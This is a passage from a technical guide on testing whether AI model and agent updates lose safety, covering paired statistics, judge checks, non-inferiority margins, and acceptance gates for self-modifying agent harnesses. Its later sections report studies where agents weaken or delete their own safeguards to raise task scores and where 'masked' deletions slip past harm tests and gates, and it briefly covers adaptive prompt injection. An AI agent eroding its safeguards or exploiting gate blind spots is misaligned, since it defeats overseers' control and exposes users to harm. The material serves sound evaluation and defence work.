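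An inherited attack may fail only because it was fitted to the old model, so the tester also needs attacks adapted to the candidate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. For each defence, it reports the success rate of the best attack. On one small Qwen model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with attacks adapted to the defence. On a Llama model, it rose by 11.5 points. Some defences that did best against the fixed attacks let through up to half of the adapted ones, so a tester who used only fixed attacks could have chosen the wrong defence.

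Equal search effort means using the same starting prompts, attacking program and number of attempts on both versions. The tester should also replay the attacks found against the candidate on the predecessor. An attack that works on both exposes an old weakness. If it works only on the candidate, the weakness may be new, or the search may have fitted the attack to the candidate.

### Step 5: repeat the runs

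In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the most common label for that prompt 92.5% of the time. Two single runs of the same model could therefore disagree on up to 15% of prompts, which a tester could mistake for the effect of an update.

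Replies varied more at higher temperatures, so the test should use the temperature customers will get. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs, partly because of tiny differences in computer arithmetic and partly because of an inconsistent judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

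Testers can measure this background variation by comparing the predecessor with itself. When Wang and Qi did this with an airline customer-service agent, the outcome changed on 8% of 50 tasks. They counted only changes above that level as effects of an update.

Both versions also need the same number of runs per case. Suppose a system answers a request harmfully 5% of the time, and the tester counts the case as failed if any run is harmful. The chance of failing the case is 5% with one run and about 40% with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A candidate given ten runs would therefore look much worse than an equally safe predecessor given one. Extra runs cannot make up for too few cases, because they measure the same requests more precisely without covering new ones.

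Wang and Qi noticed that when a simulation failed for technical reasons, it stayed in the results as an empty transcript and the software reported no error. An empty transcript contains nothing harmful, so a safety test that doesn't check for failed runs could count it as safe.

### Step 6: keep one judge and check it

The same judge, with the same instructions and settings, should score both versions. When Larsen had two models judge the same replies, the models disagreed on 11%. If one had scored the predecessor and the other the candidate, these disagreements alone could have produced an apparent gain or loss. A developer that changes its judge therefore has to rescore the predecessor's replies, which it can do only if it kept their full text. The judge should not know which version wrote a reply.

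A single judge can still treat the two versions unequally, because its errors can depend on the model it is judging. In the invented figures from the first section, the predecessor gives 16 harmful answers to 200 harmful requests and the candidate gives 24. If the judge spots 15 of the 16 but only 15 of the 24, both versions appear to have safety recall of 92.5%, which hides the regression.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found such differences when it compared four automated judges with human labels on replies that attacks had produced. On balanced samples, half harmful and half harmless, many judges did little better than guessing. On replies to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma model. Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy, since they were nearly unanimous but wrong on some kinds of request.

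These accuracy figures are probably lower than a judge would achieve in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, the replies that are easy to classify. It also excluded harmful replies that the first judge had missed, so the study cannot measure how often judges miss harm, an error that makes safety recall look too high. To catch such errors, human reviewers have to label a sample of replies from both versions that includes some the judge marked as safe.

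Raw accuracy is a poor summary of this check. A judge that calls every reply safe would be right on 92% of the predecessor's replies in the example above. Wang and Qi instead measure a judge's strength with the Matthews correlation, which compares its verdicts with trusted ones:

strength = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In a safety test, TP and TN are the numbers of harmful and safe replies that the judge labels correctly, FP is the number of safe replies it calls harmful, and FN is the number of harmful replies it calls safe. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. The tester needs to check FN separately because two judges with the same score can make opposite mistakes. To establish that a judge misses at most 5% of harmful cases, the tester would need to see it catch every one of about 59 separate harmful cases.

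Wang and Qi had a practical reason to measure strength. Their company's platform improves customers' agents automatically, and before it retrains a model, an AI judge scores the diversity of the training data from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions were to reward data drawn from many different tasks and penalise data dominated by a few. Everyone had assumed that the judge worked because it always returned a score.

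To test it, they made training sets with different degrees of imbalance and varied the judge model, its instructions and other conditions. This gave 172 settings, each run ten times. With data from three tasks, the judge in use returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, even as the most common task's share of the examples rose from a third to 83%. It gave the same score when they removed all mention of imbalance from its input. With six tasks, its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as imbalance grew. The score was the same at every level of imbalance in 9 of the experiment's 37 configurations, all with this judge. Two larger models responded to imbalance on the same inputs.

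The case comes from one company, and the judge was scoring training data, not safety. But a safety judge could ignore part of its instructions in the same way, and the scores and error messages might not reveal it. Wang and Qi's remedy is to remove the property that the judge should detect and check that the score changes, which took them 40 calls to the judge. For a safety judge, the tester could cut the harmful part out of a harmful reply and see whether the label changes.

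Clearer instructions also helped. When Wang and Qi told the judge to give a score of at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, it did so in all 16 settings where the rule applied. Because the judge had worked in some set-ups and failed in others, they treat its strength as unmeasured after any change to its model or settings. They suggest keeping a balanced set of labelled examples and rescoring it after each change.

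### When old evidence can be reused

A developer that releases frequent updates may lack the resources to repeat every test for each one. Reynolds proposes comparing the old test with the new claim in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. Evidence carries over where these match, or where separate evidence shows that a difference does not affect the conclusion. Two versions do not match just because they share a product name. The rule applies to safety tests roughly as follows.

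| What changed | Can be reused | Must be collected again |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt, filter or tool | Cases, expected behaviour, judge's instructions, predecessor's replies | Candidate's replies, check of the judge on them |
| Judge | Both versions' replies, human labels | All of the judge's labels, its measured strength |
| Safety policy | Cases and replies | Expected behaviour and labels in the affected categories, for both versions |
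| Users' requests or attackers' methods | Old cases, as a test of known failures | New cases, run on both versions |
| Hosted model, in unknown ways | Cases and expected behaviour | Both versions' replies, if the predecessor is still available |

The predecessor's stored replies can be reused only if they were produced with the same tools, settings and number of runs as the candidate's. If the provider does not let customers freeze a version or find out what changed, Reynolds recommends approving a narrower use or attaching conditions.

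Evidence about an unchanged part can also become unreliable when another part changes. Suppose a filter stopped 12 of the old model's 16 harmful answers, so four reached users. If the new model gives 24 harmful answers, the filter would stop 18 at the same rate, and six would reach users. But if the new model phrases harmful answers in ways that the filter detects less well, the filter might stop only 12 and let the other 12 through.

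Reynolds describes the same problem with lawyers who catch 90% of the errors in AI-drafted memos on average. They easily spot an invented citation but may miss a relevant case that the memo leaves out, so they catch a smaller share of the errors from a system that mostly omits cases, even though the 90% average is correct. After a model update, the developer therefore has to retest the filter on the new model's replies, even if the filter has not changed.

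## Measuring the change and deciding whether recall has fallen

Once the judge has labelled both versions' replies, every test case has two labels. In another invented example, the predecessor safely handles 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a regression set, and the candidate handles 945.

| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Predecessor safe** | 933 | 17 |
| **Predecessor unsafe** | 12 | 38 |

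Safety recall falls from 95.0% to 94.5%. The 17 newly unsafe cases and the 12 newly safe ones are *discordant*, meaning the two versions' labels differ. The developer has to decide whether the candidate is really less safe and whether the loss is small enough to accept.

### What each measure misses

A drop of half a point looks minor, but splitting the same requests by category gives a different picture.

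| Category | Cases | Predecessor recall | Candidate recall | Newly unsafe | Newly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 95.0% | 96.5% | 2 | 8 |
| Violence | 300 | 94.7% | 94.3% | 3 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 95.0% | 92.0% | 8 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | 100 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 4 | 0 |

The gain on fraud offsets more than half of the losses elsewhere in overall recall. Recall per category shows a four-point drop on biological weapons, but that drop comes from four cases. If a case whose result changes is equally likely to get better or worse, all four will get worse one time in 16. Recall for a single category is noisier than overall recall because it is measured on fewer cases.

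*Severity-weighted recall* multiplies each case by a weight for the seriousness of the harm:

weighted recall = sum of (weight × cases handled safely) ÷ sum of (weight × all cases)

With weights of 1 for fraud, 2 for violence, 3 for self-harm and 10 for biological weapons, weighted recall falls from 95.3% to 93.2%, about four times the unweighted drop. A developer could instead give fraud a weight of 3, because it is the most common harm, and everything else a weight of 1. Weighted recall would then rise from 95.0% to 95.4%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that severity scores do not measure risk without further assumptions about how likely each event is, what its consequences would be and how much events overlap. A test set with 100 requests about biological weapons, for example, does not show how often people send such requests.

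Gains on other cases cannot cancel out the count of newly unsafe cases. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instruction document and keep any rewrite that raises their average score on a set of test tasks. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of workplace questions, rewrites that passed this rule made an agent using DeepSeek-V4 fail 42.8% of the tasks it could previously solve. These tasks tested capability, not safety.

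However, the count leaves out the 12 cases that the update fixed, and it grows with the size of the test set. Some labels also change by chance, so a tester should compare the 17 with the same count from two runs of the predecessor.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose reporting the share of requests on which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. In the example it is 2.9%. The share does not distinguish changes that improve safety from changes that weaken it, so it would be the same if 12 cases had become unsafe and 17 safe. Abbas and colleagues also note that it does not count changes in content within the same type of outcome. If both versions answer a question about a poison but only the candidate gives the dose, the share does not change. It is useful mainly for choosing which replies people should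 read and for working out how many cases the next test needs.

A developer should publish recall for each category with the numbers of newly unsafe and newly safe cases. Readers can then calculate the other measures using their own weights. None of these measures corrects for harmful behaviour the judge never saw.

### Recall needs over-refusal beside it

If an update raises recall by making the model refuse more harmless requests too, a tester who measures only recall will mistake the change for progress. In the extreme case, a model that refuses everything has a recall of 100%.

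*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) introduces a small correcting layer for safety classifiers, the filters that label each exchange with a model safe or unsafe. The layer uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that a verdict conflicts with the operator's policy, and reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. On one public dataset, it had the following effects on three classifiers.

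| Classifier | Previously missed harmful items now caught | Harmless items blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |

Beaver improved most according to the middle column, but it also began to block almost five times as many harmless items, while WildGuard blocked far fewer than before. The middle column also covers only previously missed items, so it does not measure recall. It leaves out any harmful items that the layer changes from a correct block to a pass.

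In a separate experiment, Sandoval and Topcu retrained Llama-Guard-3 itself on new examples. Its recall rose from 76.3% to 82.5%, but the share of harmless items it blocked also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. With a refitted correcting layer on top, recall was 79.1% and 3.1% of harmless items were blocked. A gate based on recall alone would have selected the version without the layer, even though that version exceeded the researchers' limit on over-blocking in four of five training runs.

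Small changes in over-refusal matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 90 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. If the over-refusal rate rises from 1% to 2%, the filter blocks 198 harmless requests. The over-refusal rate therefore needs its own test and margin.

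### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

The usual significance test for paired results is *McNemar's test*. It uses only the discordant cases, where the two versions disagree, and assumes that each is equally likely to be newly safe or newly unsafe. Under that assumption, the chance of 17 or more newly unsafe cases out of the 29 in the example is 23%. This is well above the customary 5% threshold, so the drop is not statistically significant.

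The data behind that result are compatible with no change but also with a drop of more than a full point, so they do not show that safety held up. OpenAI likewise left open how large some of GPT-5.3 Instant's declines might be when it described them as having low statistical significance.

Small tests make the problem worse, because a developer that only has to avoid a significant drop can improve its chances of passing by testing less. Suppose a developer runs only 100 cases and recall falls from 95% to 91%, with five newly unsafe cases and one newly safe. McNemar's test gives p = 0.11, so the four-point drop is not significant. With four or fewer discordant cases, the test cannot reach the 5% level even if all of them are newly unsafe.

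In a very large test, by contrast, even a very small drop can be statistically significant. With 100,000 cases, 2.9% of them discordant, a drop of 0.1 percentage points would be significant, although the developer may have good reason to accept it. The release decision depends partly on the size of the loss, which a p-value does not measure.

### The non-inferiority test

A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, set it out for predictive models that a developer wants to replace. Let *d* be the candidate's true recall minus the predecessor's, and let Δ be the margin. The two hypotheses are:

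- H₀: d ≤ −Δ (the candidate is worse by at least the margin)
- H₁: d > −Δ (any loss is smaller than the margin)

The tester assumes H₀ until the data contradict it. In practice, this means calculating the largest loss that is still plausible and checking that it is smaller than the margin. With *n* cases, *u* newly unsafe and *s* newly safe:

change = (s − u) ÷ n

standard error = √[(s + u) − (s − u)² ÷ n] ÷ n

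lower bound = change − 1.645 × standard error

The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so a candidate whose true drop in recall exactly equals the margin passes about 5% of the time. In the example, the change is −0.5 points and the standard error is √(29 − 0.025) ÷ 1,000, or 0.54 points. The lower bound is −0.5 − 1.645 × 0.54, which is about −1.4 points.

| Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
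| McNemar's test | p = 0.23 | No significant drop |
| Non-inferiority, two-point margin | −1.4 is above −2 | Pass |
| Non-inferiority, one-point margin | −1.4 is below −1 | Fail |

Failing the test at a one-point margin is inconclusive here because the corresponding upper bound is +0.4, so the candidate could be slightly safer than the predecessor. The developer can collect more evidence, improve the candidate or keep the predecessor. An upper bound below −1 would have shown a loss larger than the margin.

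Running both versions on the same cases makes the test much more precise because it avoids the noise that differences in difficulty between two sets would add. If the tester had sent each version a different set of 1,000 requests and found the same recall, the standard error would have been about 1.0 points and the lower bound −2.1, so the candidate would have failed even the two-point margin.

The formula is unreliable when discordant cases are very rare. If there are none, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the tester could be certain that nothing had changed. An exact calculation is better here. If 100 requests about biological weapons produce no newly unsafe case, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as 3%.

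### How many cases the test needs

The tester should choose the number of cases before the comparison, because a test that is too small will reject many good candidates. If the two versions are in fact equally safe, the approximate number is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × discordant share ÷ margin²

The figure 0.842 gives the test 80% *power*, the chance that an equally safe candidate passes. With 4% of cases discordant and a one-point margin, the tester needs about 2,470 harmful cases (6.185 × 0.04 ÷ 0.0001). A two-point margin requires about 620, and a half-point margin about 9,900. In the example above, with 1,000 cases and 2.9% discordant, an equally safe candidate would have passed the test at a one-point margin only about 58% of the time.

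Hong and colleagues give a more general version of the formula, which adds the expected change to the margin before squaring. If the developer expects to lose half a point and the margin is one point, only half a point remains, and the test needs about 9,900 cases instead of 2,470. They checked the formula by simulation on a different measure of accuracy, also with a one-point margin. At the sample size calculated for 80% power, 80.2% of the simulated tests passed.

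The discordant share is unknown before the test, so the tester has to estimate it from a pilot. Running the predecessor twice gives a rough minimum, because an update usually adds real changes to the random ones. In Larsen's experiments, the discordant share between two runs of one model could reach 15%. At that share, a one-point margin would need about 9,300 cases. Averaging several runs per case reduces the random variation.

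All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Test sets often contain ten paraphrases of one request, or the same task in several harnesses, and such cases tend to succeed or fail together. Hong and colleagues simulated the effect with 50 to 200 groups of related cases. In one setting with strong correlation, 95% intervals for recall that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 20% of the time. Intervals that treated each group as the unit of evidence did so close to 95% of the time.

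The loss of precision can change the result. Suppose the 1,000 requests in the example are 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, and the changes within each group have a correlation of 0.5. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the standard formula for correlated results. Under that formula, each group of ten counts as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent cases, and the whole set counts as about 182. The lower bound falls from −1.4 to −2.6 points, so the candidate no longer passes the two-point margin.

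### Testing many categories at once

A policy with 20 categories of harm could require the candidate to pass a non-inferiority test in each. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a candidate as safe as the current model passes all of them with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The developer would reject nearly every good update and soon be tempted to ignore the requirement.

To give an equally safe candidate an 80% chance of passing all 20 tests, each test needs about 98.9% power, which takes two and a half times as many cases as 80% power. At 4% discordance and a one-point margin, that is about 6,200 cases per category, or 124,000 in total. With two-point margins, the total is about 31,000.

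Requiring a candidate to pass the test in every category limits false approvals. A candidate that is worse than the margin allows in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and so at most a 5% chance of being approved. The tests therefore need no correction for multiple comparisons.

Searching 20 categories for significant drops increases the risk of both false alarms and missed drops. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. To prevent this, testers often require stronger evidence in each category, such as p below 0.0025, but this makes real drops in small categories even harder to detect.

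A workable release gate can use large samples and tight margins for a few categories where a failure would be severe, and test the remaining categories in groups with somewhat wider margins. The developer has to choose the groups before it sees the results, because otherwise it could offset each loss by grouping it with a gain. Testers can still report every category's result and examine large drops without treating each as an automatic failure.

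### Small losses across many releases

If ten releases in a row each lose one point of recall, recall falls from 95% to 85%, and the share of harmful requests that get through triples from 5% to 15%. Each release can still pass a test against its immediate predecessor if the test allows a drop of slightly more than one point.

The remedy is to compare each candidate with both its predecessor and a fixed baseline, such as the last version that went through a full safety review. A two-point limit on the total loss would stop the decline after about two releases. The developer should raise the baseline when safety improves, and should have to justify lowering it. It also has to keep the baseline version runnable so that testers can try new cases on it.

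Sandoval and Topcu's correcting layer shows how a gate behaves over many updates. They simulated 100 shifts in what users were sending, each caused by a type of harm that the layer had not seen in training. When a monitor raised an alarm, the system refitted the layer on newly labelled items and tested it on 300 others. The gate accepted the new layer if recall was at most five points below its level before the shift and over-blocking at most five points above. It accepted 79 updates. Compared with the layer that each one replaced, on the same 300 items, they had these effects:

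| | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Median change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety recall | 44 | 27 | 8 | +1.4 points | −4.1 to +9.8 |
| Over-blocking | 25 | 42 | 12 | 0.0 points | −1.3 to +0.9 |

The updates did more good than harm, but the gate let through eight that lowered measured recall. The rule permits this because it compares the new layer with the level before the shift, so a layer can pass while doing worse than the one it replaces. The rule also permits it because it applies the tolerance to the measured recall itself instead of to a confidence bound.

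The second reason matters because Sandoval and Topcu report a standard error of three to seven points on each recall reading. If the error is five points, a layer whose true recall is ten points below the old level passes about 16% of the time. To pass a proper non-inferiority test with that error, a layer would have to score about three points above the old level. With recall near 80%, the gate would need roughly 400 harmful items to support a five-point margin. The researchers give the mix of test items for only one episode, in which a fifth were harmful. At that rate, a set of 300 would contain about 60 harmful items. A median gain of 1.4 points would then be about one item, so some of the 44 gains and eight losses are probably due to chance.

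The small test also caused a mistaken rejection in that episode. A refitted layer failed the gate on 300 items but met the same standard when the researchers tested it on 2,820.

In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu ran several shifts in a row on the same system. After each accepted update, that update's own test reading became the standard for the next. The longest sequence had four accepted updates, so allowing a five-point loss each time could permit a total loss of 20 points. A reading that was low by chance would also lower the standard for every later version, even if true recall had not changed.

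### Testing until the candidate passes

A developer can make a sound test unreliable by repeating it until the candidate passes. A candidate exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing each fresh test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Checking the results after every hundred cases and stopping at the first pass also raises its chance of passing.

Choosing the best of several candidates creates another bias, the optimizer's curse, which Wang and colleagues discuss. Suppose ten candidates all have a true recall of 95% and the developer tests each on its own 1,000 cases. The best will score about 96% on average through luck alone. The developer should therefore retest the winner on cases not used to choose it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes this safeguard in its procedure for self-modifying agents, which requires fresh runs of both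 the current agent and the proposed one at each update.

*Anytime-valid* tests let the tester check the results after every case and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses one to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its own prompt. The test works like a series of bets that the new version is better. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new version solves a task, and halves it when only the old version does. The agent keeps the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. If the change is no improvement, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the tester stops.

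ZayxShawn tested the method on small Qwen models that answered school mathematics problems with some randomness. When no large improvement was available, agents that kept any change that scored higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a later audit found that 72% to 100% of these had not helped. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With PACE, agents accepted fewer than one change per run. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of cases did about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for statistical testing than for anytime-valid testing.

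PACE tests for improvement, and a candidate that merely matches its predecessor on safety would usually fail it. The bet can be changed to fit a margin. For each case, let *x* be +1 if it is newly safe, −1 if newly unsafe and 0 if unchanged, and multiply the stake by:

1 + 0.5 × (x + Δ)

If the candidate is worse by the margin or more, the average of *x* + Δ is zero or below, so the bets are again fair at best. In the example of 1,000 cases, a two-point margin multiplies the stake by 1.01 for each of the 971 unchanged cases, by 1.51 for each newly safe case and by 0.51 for each newly unsafe one. The stake ends at about 24, and the candidate passes. With a one-point margin it ends at about 0.16, far short of a pass. Both results agree with the ordinary non-inferiority test, but the betting test would have let the tester stop as soon as the stake reached 20. The guarantee requires the tester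 to draw cases at random, use each once and fix the size of the bets in advance.

Stopping early is only one form of repetition. PACE limits the risk for each proposed change, so an agent that proposes 200 worthless changes could still accept ten of them on average. SAGE, the gate that Wang and colleagues propose, has a similar limit and is not anytime-valid. It accepts a rewrite only if all of the following hold:

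- newly solved tasks outnumber newly broken ones after each broken task has been multiplied by a penalty of at least 1;
- an exact version of McNemar's test, adjusted for that penalty, finds the gain significant;
- the rewrite breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the agent could already solve.

With the penalty at 1, eight wins and no losses pass the significance test, but five wins and three losses do not. Across five benchmarks and four models, accepted rewrites broke a smaller share of solved tasks under SAGE than under the simpler rule in 19 of 20 settings, and an equal share in the other. Final scores rose by an average of 8.7 points, so SAGE did not achieve this just by refusing every change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reuses the same test tasks at every step and does not control the error rate over a whole run.

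To limit the risk over a series of updates, the developer can divide a fixed error budget among them. If the chance of wrongly approving each of ten releases is at most 0.5%, whatever happened in earlier ones, the chance of wrongly approving at least one is at most 5%. Each test then needs nearly twice as many cases as it would with a 5% limit of its own. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent, SEA, that works this way and records each approval against its budget. On 52 programming tasks, SEA's mechanisms raised the number solved from 29 to 34 with one model and from 24 to 28 with another. These results come from single runs and measure task performance, so they do not test the error guarantee.

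*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* leaves open the conjecture that such guarantees still hold when an agent influences the data and the evaluator used to judge it. Careful statistics also cannot fix a gate that measures only task performance, because an agent may score better after deleting a safeguard.

### Who sets the margin

Statistics cannot determine how much safety a developer may give up. Hong and colleagues write that the margin should reflect what counts as a meaningful difference in the field. For safety recall, a useful first step is to convert the margin into a number of harmful answers. If people send a service 10,000 requests a month for help with fraud, a one-percentage-point loss means 100 more harmful answers a month. The same margin allows a larger proportional increase in harmful answers when the system is safer to begin with. A fall from 95% to 94%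 increases them by a fifth, while a fall from 99.5% to 98.5% triples them.

The developer benefits from a wide margin, because it makes releases easier and tests cheaper. Abbas and colleagues argue that a system's operator should not set its safety limits alone. They suggest that sector regulators, independent reviewers or the communities that bear the risk could set them, and that the operator should at least publish the limits with its reasons. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no data on how such arrangements work. Even if the developer sets the margin itself, publishing it before the test would prevent it from choosing two points after seeing a lower bound of −1.4.

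A margin of zero does not work as a test, even for severe harms, where it seems natural to accept no loss. The candidate would pass only if the test showed that it was safer than its predecessor, and an equally safe candidate would pass only 5% of the time. Blocking the release after any newly unsafe case would also reject many equally safe candidates. If each of 100 severe cases has a 1% chance of changing from safe to unsafe at random, at least one will change in 63% of comparisons between equally safe versions.

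Abbas and colleagues treat severe harms as hard limits on the probability of failure, which no gain in usefulness can offset. The limits apply within each affected group of users as well as on average. A developer could combine such a limit with a very small margin and a rule that people investigate every newly unsafe case in the severe categories by rerunning it several times on both versions. If the candidate failed repeatedly where the predecessor did not, the developer would fix the failure before release.

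The hard limit needs a separate, large test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 severe requests gets through, a developer needs the candidate to handle about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. If the developer has only 100 such cases, then even if the candidate refuses every request, the results support a limit of only about 3%, and the developer should report that figure.

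## Acceptance gates for agents that edit their own safeguards

An agent that edits its own harness can go through hundreds of updates without anyone reading them, so the acceptance gate alone determines which ones are released. Adding a safety test to a gate that measures only task performance helps, but experiments published in 2026 showed that such a test can miss several kinds of safety loss.

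### How the loop works

A model proposes each change, such as a shorter rule or a new tool, after reviewing how the agent did on earlier tasks. If the gate accepts the change, the next round starts from the changed agent, so any weakness the gate missed carries over. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026), a stronger model writes the edits, but fixed code decides which to keep. The code reruns tasks that failed for technical reasons, checks that the edit took effect and applies a paired test.

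Agents can become less safe in such loops without an attack or any change to the model's weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls this misevolution. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since found weaknesses in the memories, skills and tools that agents build for themselves.

So and colleagues measured how often a model weakened safeguards when it could freely rewrite a harness to make it cheaper to run. According to an AI judge, 14% of its proposals weakened a safeguard that was still intact, and the gates accepted such a proposal in 7.8% of rounds. The model rarely deleted a safeguard outright. In one case, a rule told the agent to check whose account it was in after every login, and the model limited the check to logins where the agent was already unsure. When this rule was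 the only safeguard, the agent caused harm in 63% of test runs with the new wording and 38% with the old.

### Safeguards that cover for each other

Most experiments in *Masked Erosion*, by So and colleagues, concern harnesses in which several safeguards prevent the same harm. In AppWorld, the main test environment, an agent writes code to carry out a user's requests in simulated apps such as Gmail and Amazon. The agent's notes contain login details. In the trap tasks, the note for the relevant app holds another user's working credentials, which the task never requires. A program records harm if the agent logs in with them and then uses the account.

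The harness starts with four written safeguards:

- an owner label, which names the user that each note belongs to;
- a credential check, which allows the agent to use a noted credential only if it matches the requester's own;
- an account check, which tells the agent to confirm after logging in that the account is the requester's;
- a caution rule, which tells it never to act on another person's account.

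So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards on 60 trap tasks, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent.

| Safeguards present | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.0% |
| Owner label only | 0.0% |
| Credential check only | 0.8% |
| Account check and caution rule | 5.8% |
| Caution rule only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

They call a harness protected if it causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, which means a safety recall of at least 95%. Its *redundancy* is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would push harm above 5%. The full harness has a redundancy of two. It stays protected after losing any one safeguard, but removing both the owner label and the credential check raises harm to 5.8%.

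If an edit deletes only the owner label, the credential check still prevents almost all the harm. This is called a *masked* deletion (So et al.). Measured harm hardly changes, but redundancy falls from two safeguards to one. On fresh tasks, masked deletions caused new harm in 1.6% of cases, while deletions that left the harness unprotected caused it in 42%. At the 1.6% rate, a batch with four trap tasks would reveal new harm only about 6% of the time (1 − 0.984⁴). Testing more traps would not solve the problem, because the candidate does meet the 5% limit. No test of its present behaviour can measure the protection it has lost against a later failure.

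### What the gates let through

So and colleagues ran 411 loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting a randomly chosen safeguard in each round, and in the other 18, a model rewrote the text. Most loops ran for up to eight rounds with batches of 40 tasks, about four of which were traps. The table shows the results for five of the rules in AppWorld, with six loops per rule.

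| The gate accepts a candidate if | Harnesses left unprotected | Average redundancy left | Harmless tasks solved | Misuse under a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 36% | 48% |
| it solves more tasks and shows no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 41% | 40% |
| it solves more tasks and passes a 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 44% | 21% |
| it solves more tasks and stays protected without any one of its safeguards | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 37% | 4% |
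| a paired significance test finds that it solves more tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 39% | 0.4% |

The simple score gate mostly responded to noise. It accepted 63% of masked deletions, but it would also have accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. The apparent gains did not carry over to new tasks, where its final harnesses solved 36% and the original solved 40%. Another score gate, which required a candidate to do no worse on either half of the batch and better on at least one, left two of six harnesses unprotected.

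The significance gate used McNemar's test and accepted only 4% of deletions. But it would also have passed only 8% of edits that really raised task success by 7.5 points, compared with 96% under the simple score gate. Its protection weakens over many rounds. For a harness under this gate, So and colleagues project a 19% chance of being unprotected after 64 rounds and a 77% chance after 200.

The 120-run audit kept every harness protected, but five of the six ended with a redundancy of one. In a variant of the second environment where each trap had exactly one safeguard, the same audit rejected all 23 deletions that the score gate had accepted. A large audit therefore works well when each deletion causes visible harm, but it cannot preserve overlapping safeguards.

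### When deleting a safeguard really helps

A significance test can reject gains that are due to chance, but some safeguards do slow the agent down. In OpsSim, the second environment, the agent clears out-of-date entries from a simulated operations system, and the traps tempt it to delete entries that are still in use. One safeguard is an instruction to ask the owner before deleting anything. When So and colleagues allowed three steps per task, the agent using DeepSeek solved 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none.

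The significance gate correctly detected this gain and accepted the deletions. For three of the models tested, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was enough on its own, yet the gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it. With DeepSeek, seven of 12 harnesses ended up unprotected.

Larger batches made the loss of safeguards more likely in an experiment by So and colleagues. They gave the agent a fourth step so that the safeguards did not reduce its task success, then had the owner fail to reply on some tasks, which let them control the size of the reduction. When the safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points, loops with 20-task batches kept all six harnesses protected, while loops with 40-task batches lost protection in all six.

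The arithmetic of the test explains the difference. If no task is newly failed, the candidate needs at least five newly solved tasks to pass, because 0.5⁵ is about 3%. If a safeguard makes the agent fail 15% of tasks, deleting it gains an average of three tasks in a batch of 20 and six in a batch of 40. The gain reaches five in roughly 17% of batches of 20 and 74% of batches of 40. With batches of 120, the loops lost protection in five of six runs even when the safeguard lowered the success rate by only three points. This result is less reliable because the researchers drew these batches from only 60 distinct tasks and counted repeats as separate evidence.

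Larger batches of test cases help a non-inferiority test on safety recall, but this gate tests task success, so larger batches make the benefit of removing a safeguard easier to detect. They make a gate safer only if the gate also measures harm, and even then it can miss masked deletions.

### When another model runs the harness

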